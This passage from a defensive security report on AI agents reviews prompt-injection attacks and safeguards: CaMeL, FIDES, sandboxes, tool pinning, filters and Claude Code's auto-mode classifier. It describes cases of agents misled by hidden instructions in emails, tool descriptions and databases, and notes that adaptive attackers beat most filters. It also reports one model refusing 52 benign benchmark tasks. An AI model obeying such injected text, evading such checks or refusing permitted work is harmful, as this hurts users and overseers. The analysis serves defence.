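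The company should also test the exact version of the model it runs. To fit a model on cheaper hardware, owners often compress it by storing each parameter with fewer bits, and SentinelLABS found that 72 per cent of the formats on exposed servers used only four. Compression can change a model's behaviour, so a published result for the full model may not hold for the compressed copy. An attacker can download the same copy and rewrite an injection until it works, without sending the company any suspicious messages. Downloaded models can also contain a backdoor, as the RAGLeak experiments showed. However, a local model stays the same until the company replaces it, so the company's test results remain valid for longer than they would with a service that the provider updates.

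### Local tool servers and a provider's security staff

To reduce leaks, the NSA advises organisations to "always prefer a local instance" of an MCP server when they process private data. The Asana case supports this advice, since a local project planner would have served only one organisation. But the advice concerns tool servers, and if the model runs in the cloud, results from a local database server still go to the model's provider.

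Running a local server as the NSA recommends also takes a lot of work. The agency advises strict code review, an inventory of versions and known flaws, and regular scans of the internal network for MCP servers that are open, outdated or unauthorised. It wrote the guidance partly for national security systems and defence contractors, many of which employ people to do this, whereas the pump company may have only one administrator, who also has other IT duties.

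Local installation doesn't make an untrustworthy server safe, either. The malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration could have supplied its tool descriptions from anywhere, and installing it on the clerk's machine without a sandbox would have given it access to her files as well.

Cloud providers have staff who install patches, watch for abuse and cut off attackers, and their default settings can protect customers who never think about security. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) examined 76 remote MCP servers. Of the 56 on Smithery, a commercial hosting platform, 53 required a login and none let strangers list their tools. Of the 20 hosted elsewhere, 10 required a login and 7 were open. The sample is small, and Sohail points out that careful developers may be more likely to choose Smithery.

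Relying on a few large providers also has drawbacks. In the same study, 65 of the 76 servers were on Cloudflare's network, so a single failure there could have cut off most of them. Requiring a login keeps strangers out, but it also prevents independent researchers from checking tool descriptions for malicious instructions. A provider's security staff can recognise a stolen password or a flood of requests, but they don't know whether a sales clerk should be reading the directors' salary review.

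### Which arrangement suits which organisation

The all-cloud arrangement is the better choice for a small organisation with nobody to maintain servers, especially if its mail and documents are already with a provider. The organisation should buy a business product with short or zero data retention rather than let staff use personal accounts, and it still has to set the permissions on its own documents.

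A cloud model with a local index and local tool servers suits an organisation that already maintains some servers competently and wants a model it cannot run itself. The pump company is in this position, since its customer database is already behind its firewall. It can keep its most sensitive folders out of the index, and a break-in at the provider would expose only the text the provider had stored, rather than the whole archive.

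Running everything locally is best for organisations that are not allowed to send their text to outsiders, such as some defence contractors, and that have staff to patch and monitor the system at all hours. Without those staff, a local deployment may well be less secure than the cloud, because an unpatched model server can expose the documents that the organisation kept in-house to protect.

A local model with remote tools works well when the prompts are confidential but the tools need very little information. A law firm could analyse a client's papers on its own machines and send only a judgment's citation to a public case-law service. This setup is a poor choice if the tools take free text or store the firm's records, because confidential material then leaves the firm's machines through them.

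An organisation can also divide its work by permission tier. The pump company could send questions about the handbook and product manuals to a cloud model, and questions about salaries to a smaller local model. Ordinary software would have to choose the model based on the documents' tier before either model read them.

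## Tests of safeguards

A hidden instruction in a customer's email can reach a company's assistant whether it is working with documents, tools or a shell, so the company needs safeguards that work for all three. A useful test of a safeguard measures how many attacks it stops, how much legitimate work it blocks and how much time it adds. Many published tests measure only the attacks stopped, and they use attacks that the defender already knew about.

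### Filters and trained resistance

The safeguards that are easiest to add try to recognise attacks without changing the assistant's design. A filter can block incoming text that looks like an instruction to the model. Developers can also mark outside text as data, repeat the user's request after it, or train the model on examples of attacks until it ignores them.

These defences often do very well on a fixed list of attacks. Even a perfect score shows only that a filter blocks those wordings and perhaps some similar ones. A real attacker can see which wordings fail and try others.

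*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against users who try to get forbidden answers. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Against two defences that mark outside text or repeat the user's request, known attacks succeeded in as few as 1 per cent of cases and adapted ones in more than 95 per cent.

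The results show that a near-zero success rate for known attacks is very weak evidence that a defense would stop a determined attacker. They can't be used to conclude that nine in ten malicious emails would get through, because the researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power and some of their methods require access to a model's internals.

Newer models resist injected instructions better, but not completely. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test by the security company Gray Swan in which all 13 leading models sometimes complied with such instructions. Their compliance rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent over 272,000 attacks. Even at the lowest rate, an attacker who sent 200 emails would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once if each attempt were independent (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

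The effectiveness of warnings in the context also depends on the model. Han found that the label telling a model to inspect a tool's code worked because of that instruction, since a meaningless label of the same length had almost no effect. When a false memory recorded that the user had approved the tool, one of three models still followed the label, while the other two mostly followed the memory. Adding a note that the memory was unverified reduced the share of trials in which the model complied with the attack to 4.4 per cent. Han regards such labels as a soft gate that can't replace permissions or a sandbox.

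### What counts as a block

Many filters can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person, and the published result can depend on how the evaluation treats referrals. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) show this in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, an audit of their own defence, CASCADE. It combines fixed patterns with a comparison of embeddings, and can also use a local language model as a further check.

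Without the language model, CASCADE allowed 1,525 of 5,000 test texts, blocked 51 and referred 3,424 to a person.

| | Referrals count as blocks | Only outright blocks count |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped | 3,297 of 3,479 (94.8%) | 28 of 3,479 (0.8%) |
| Harmless texts stopped | 178 of 1,521 (11.7%) | 23 of 1,521 (1.5%) |

A vendor could truthfully advertise either 94.8 per cent detection or 1.5 per cent false alarms, but a buyer would not get both at once. Neither figure includes the human workload, since a person would have to read 68.5 per cent of the test texts. That share would be smaller in ordinary use, because seven in ten of the test texts were attacks and ordinary traffic contains fewer. CASCADE would still refer about 100 of every 1,000 harmless texts for review if it performed as it did in the test.

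Adding the language model turned 1,492 referrals into blocks, all but 49 of them correct. This cut the queue to 38.6 per cent of the texts, but each of the 1,628 second opinions took about 2.5 seconds. If referrals count as blocks, the detection rate does not change, so the usual statistics would not show either the benefit or the delay.

The test texts also made attacks too easy to detect. About two thirds of them consisted of a message inside one of five fixed frames, and each frame appeared only with attacks or only with harmless messages. A rule based only on the frame caught 72.8 per cent of all attacks without a false alarm. On distinct texts without frames, CASCADE blocked or referred 85.8 per cent of attacks and 21.1 per cent of harmless texts. All 23 harmless texts that it blocked outright, including one asking how to reset a forgotten password, had triggered a check meant for outgoing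 answers. The check reacted to words such as "password".

Other defences for MCP have similar problems. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed six and found only three with a usable false-alarm rate. One of these, MCPShield, rejected between 2.35 and 29.41 per cent of harmless servers, depending on the model it used. Each team also used its own test data, so the published numbers can't be used to rank the defences.

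### CaMeL on one task

A different approach is to limit what can happen if a model is misled by an injected instruction. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates the model that plans from the model that reads outside text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts in detail. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to send a customer's quotation to the address given in this morning's complaint.

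1. A planning model receives the clerk's request and the tool descriptions, but not the email. It writes a short program to fetch the email, extract an address, fetch the quotation and send it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and gives it to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return an address.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and permitted readers. The address came from an outside email. Only the sales staff and the customer's registered contact may read the quotation.
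4. Before the program sends anything, the interpreter passes the call and its labels to a policy, a small function that allows or refuses it. The company's policy allows the message only if the recipient may read the quotation.

If the email also contains hidden text asking for other customers' prices, the planning model never receives it, and the program has no step that looks up prices. The hidden text could still make the quarantined model return a competitor's address, but the policy would then block the message because the competitor is not among the people allowed to read the quotation. The policy would also block a message to a genuine new address until somebody registered it.

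Researchers often test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, chat, banking and travel systems, with attacks hidden in the data. According to the summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL originally stopped nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL with more recent models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). They split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and gave each model 949 tasks with an injection.

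| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, so the table shows only the effect of separating planning from reading. The improvement is very large for GPT-4.1. The newest models had almost no room to improve because they already resisted these fixed attacks. The case for using CaMeL with such models therefore depends on whether it stops attackers who adapt, which the researchers did not test. They warn that GPT-5.5's result of zero successful attacks may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark.

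CaMeL also lowered the completion rate on 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. The planning model has to write its program before it has seen any data, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns. A vague request such as "deal with the morning's mail" is hard to plan without reading the mail. On AgentDojo, Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 tasks when they contained no attack, possibly because it recognised the benchmark.

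### Where the separation leaks

All the attacks that still succeeded got in where one agent gave instructions to another. In a demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents to send a coworker a summary of job applicants, and planted an instruction in the applicants' database. All three agents followed CaMeL's rules, and the agent that read the database and the one that coordinated the work both kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and added an email to an outside address.

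The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. None of the 949 attack attempts per model succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 per cent. The second channel lowered task completion by another 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point with the two strongest models.

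Outside text can still influence which branch of a program runs. If the plan refunds customers whose complaints are urgent, a customer may get a refund by writing that theirs is urgent, even though this adds no new action to the plan.

When checks run during execution, a program may fail at its last step after doing everything else. Nikolaou and colleagues address this problem with CaMeLoT, which converts the program into a diagram of its possible paths and checks them before any tool runs. If the pump company requires approval for every refund, CaMeLoT can reject a program with a path that skips the approval and identify that path for the planning model to repair. CaMeLoT handles loops cautiously by design, so it may also reject some safe programs.

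### FIDES and its successors

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design in which the model chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. FIDES labels every piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. If that answer can only be yes or no, an attacker has little room to insert a new instruction. If the planning model opens the variable instead, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy may refuse its next tool call.

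Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older model. The columns for the four settings show the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Set-up | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
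| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

In FIDES, the policy checks provided the security guarantee, and hiding text in variables reduced how much those checks disrupted ordinary work. The paper reports that FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent with the same policy checks. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50 per cent of tasks and the unprotected agent completed 84 per cent. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's advantage over the agent with checks grew to 16 per cent, so better models probably reduce the number of tasks lost to the protections. Some of the lost tasks were unsafe by design, such as reading a bill and following whatever instructions it contained.

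The results of zero successful attacks depend on two choices the researchers made. AgentDojo scored three attacks on the full version of FIDES as successful, but the researchers judged that none was a real success, for example because the policy permitted the action. They also labelled a field as untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas a company has to assign its labels without knowing where an attacker will write.

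In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a library for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), a tool without a label counts as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets a label leaves a gap in the protection. After an agent has read untrusted text, the rest of its run is untrusted too, unless the developer removes that text.

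GitHub's MCP server can now supply labels, and GitHub's command-line assistant can enforce them for some tools if the user switches on an experimental setting, according to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*. The page gives an example that works much like Bhatt and colleagues' rule about participants. Alex's assistant reads an email from Priya and another from Marco, so only people who may read both may receive a reply based on them:

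{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The assistant therefore can't send Priya's sales figures to Marco without asking Alex. The labels would also have stopped Invariant Labs' attack through a public GitHub issue, because an agent that has read both untrusted and private text may not post publicly. But the server labels everything in a private repository as trusted, including a customer's bug report that an employee has copied there.

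Dividing the work among more agents can keep a label from spreading to everything. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that giving the sensitive tools to particular agents reduced the loss of useful work. But the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. The analysis used models of agent structures and ran no language models, so it is best read as design advice. The permission layer in *Bounded Agents* also reduced utility with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 8.6 percentage points on AgentDojo, even when a simulated person granted the necessary approvals.

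### Limits on files, networks and credentials

A sandbox limits what a process can do, whatever the model outputs. The pump company could let its developer's agent write only to a copy of the repository, deny it access to her keys, and route its network traffic through a proxy. The operating system enforces the file limits for every command the agent runs, including programs it has just written. NSA guidance names features that do this, including AppContainers on Windows and seccomp, AppArmor and SELinux on Linux.

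In the Nx attack, a folder limit blocked some of the malware's searches with Gemini, but it did not restrict the malware's ordinary code. A sandbox can't protect files that the agent's task requires it to change, such as Anuraag Gupta's. Its limits also have to be complete, as Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox showed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because every new capability needs configuring.

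An outbound allowlist names the addresses that a program may contact and blocks the rest. This can stop a leak even after the model has followed an injected instruction. But data can still leave through an allowed service. EchoLeak sent data out through an approved Microsoft address, and the Nx malware published the data it stole on GitHub, which most software developers would have to allow. The NSA advises companies to permit specific addresses and access methods rather than whole sites. For example, the pump company could let the agent download from the company's GitHub repository but not create a new one.

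Short-lived credentials are less useful to a thief. If the GitHub tokens stolen in the Nx attack had expired after an hour, the attacker would have had much less time to publish the victims' private repositories. A short lifetime does not help against an agent that already holds a valid token and misuses it immediately.

### Pinning tool definitions

Pinning is a defence against rug pulls. When the clerk approves the currency converter, the host computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each tool's name, description and schema. It recomputes the hashes whenever the server sends its list of tools. If a single character has changed, the hash differs and the host withholds the tool until somebody approves the new version.

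This would have caught the rug pull in the WhatsApp demonstration, but it does not catch a description that was malicious from the beginning. It also does not detect a change in a tool's results, as in TrustShiftProbe, or in a server's code, as with postmark-mcp, so the company has to pin package versions too.

Pinning would probably produce many alerts about harmless changes. Kraishan's census showed that developers often reword their servers' summaries in the registry. If tool descriptions change as often, the clerk will get frequent approval requests and will need to see exactly which words are new.

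A digital signature can show who issued a definition and that nobody has altered it since, but a malicious publisher can sign a malicious definition. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş describe a test of a defence that combined signatures, simple rules and review by a language model. The defence reduced task success from 93.5 to 78.4 per cent and raised false alarms to 21.6 per cent. The result does not show how much of the loss came from signing, but the rules and the review are more likely causes because checking a signature is quick and exact.

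### Excessive requests

Some tool calls can overload a server, such as a search over an enormous area or a request for thousands of images. *AEGIS* (Priya, Taylor and Araujo, 2026) presents a safeguard against such calls. It is meant to work across different kinds of MCP tools, which often use different names for the same thing. For example, the maximum number of results is "limit" on one server and "maxResults" on another.

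AEGIS has a language model translate such names into a common vocabulary. AEGIS then sends a server larger and larger requests, finds the size at which errors begin, and sets a limit below it. A gateway between the agents and the servers refuses any call above the limit. The researchers judged that 441 of the 937 tools they examined, which came from 56 servers, had arguments that could cause an overload. The translation matched their labels exactly in 83 per cent of cases.

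Researchers tested the AEGIS safeguard on a single server that they had built. Without AEGIS, 196 of 200 simultaneous requests for 1,000 images each failed. With AEGIS, which had set the limit at ten images, all 200 counted as successful. AEGIS should have refused these requests, so "successful" may mean only that it refused them cleanly. Some of the other measurements can't be right, including an average processor load above the maximum. The test does show that refusing large requests keeps a server available, as would be expected.

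The limits also have drawbacks. The 118 trial runs took about eight minutes each, or nearly 16 hours in total, and a user with a good reason to request 50 images could no longer get them in one call. AEGIS also lets through calls to any tool it has not yet analysed. It is not designed to prevent data theft, though a limit on records per call would slow somebody copying the customer database.

### How well people approve commands

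Many of these safeguards end by asking a person for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably safe. A test with commands that the researchers knew to be dangerous provides better evidence.

Hyrax reports the results of that test, which Anthropic published in August 2026. People stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They stopped about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Testers may be less careful than people whose own files are at risk, but the decline during a session fits the usual explanation that people stop reading requests after seeing dozens of harmless ones.

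Users seem to review plans more carefully than individual prompts. They reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3 per cent of the prompts. Some of those rejections are surely about quality rather than safety. Still, it makes sense to ask the developer once about a plan that includes deleting a database, instead of asking her about 60 commands, one of which deletes it.

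### Automatic approval

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier, which is another AI component, judges each action in place of the user. Its default rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside and weakening security (gu-log, 2026). Users can tell the classifier which sites and storage belong to them. If Claude keeps attempting a blocked action, the user eventually gets a prompt.

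The published tests give very different pictures of how much the classifier misses.

| Test set | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls, March 2026 | Harmless calls blocked | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request, March 2026 | Harmful actions missed | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, March 2026 | Harmful actions missed | 5.7% |
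| 1,053 dangerous commands, August 2026 | Harmful actions missed | 11% |
| 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios | Harmful actions missed | 81% |

All but the last of these results come from Anthropic. The 17 per cent figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The 81 per cent figure comes from a stress test, described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, that concentrated on cases where the user's permission was unclear. It is a poor estimate for everyday work, but a careful reviewer would be most useful in those unclear cases.

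Anthropic evidently accepted some misses in return for fewer interruptions. The first stage of its two-stage classifier, used alone, blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless calls and missed 1.8 per cent of attempts to send data out. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4 per cent and misses rose to 5.7 per cent.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which ten are dangerous. At the rates in the August test, people would stop one or two of the dangerous calls, and the classifier would stop about nine. At the March rate of false alarms, the classifier would also block about 40 harmless calls, so roughly four in five of its blocks would be mistakes. This is usually acceptable, because a false alarm causes only a short delay. But the classifier would still miss about one dangerous call, which could delete the live database.

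In August Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans, saying it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested. That is a low standard, because people reviewing manually approve almost everything. Customers on Enterprise plans or using Anthropic's API still have to switch auto mode on. When auto mode launched, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. Resilient Cyber also quotes Anthropic's warning that it is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". As with other filters, testing the classifier on fixed sets of commands can't show how well it would stop an attacker who rewrites a command until it passes.

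### The NSA's recommendations and their evidence

In May 2026 the NSA made nine recommendations for organisations that use MCP. It gave no test results for them, but other work supports several. The table marks the recommendations that rest only on engineering judgement.

| Recommendation | Relevant evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choose supported projects | None that compares maintained servers with abandoned ones | Engineering judgement alone |
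| Design for boundaries | The tests of CaMeL and FIDES, and the EchoLeak and GitHub demonstrations | Experiments and vulnerability reports |
| Validate parameters | Insufficient input checking in 18 of the 24 flaws that He and colleagues studied | Vulnerability reports |
| Constrain and sandbox tools | The folder limit that stopped some of the Nx searches | Incidents |
| Sign and verify messages | None that isolates the effect of signing | Engineering judgement alone |
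| Filter and monitor outputs | Good results on known attacks, poor ones against attackers who adapt | Experiments that show limited protection |
| Log calls and detect anomalies | The recorded request that showed what had happened at PocketOS | Incidents for investigation, judgement for detection |
| Track and patch vulnerabilities | Known flaws in MCP software, and Ollama servers that stayed unpatched | Vulnerability reports and scans |
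| Scan the local network | Thousands of servers without a login on the public internet | Scans, extended to private networks by judgement |

A recommendation can be sound without a test. For example, it takes no experiment to know that an abandoned server will not receive repairs. Signing messages is harder to justify as a priority. It prevents anyone from altering or replaying a message in transit, but it does not stop a poisoned tool description, because that comes from the server that would sign it.

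The NSA describes security proxies designed to filter MCP traffic as limited and still maturing, and advises caution when they handle sensitive data. The pump company should therefore put more effort into boundaries, parameter checks and sandboxes, which still limit the damage after a filter has failed.

None of the nine recommendations in the NSA's guidance deals with approval prompts or pinned tool definitions, although the NSA elsewhere criticises MCP systems in which a trusted server can change its capabilities without asking the user again. A company could follow all nine and still accept a rewritten tool description without anyone reading it.
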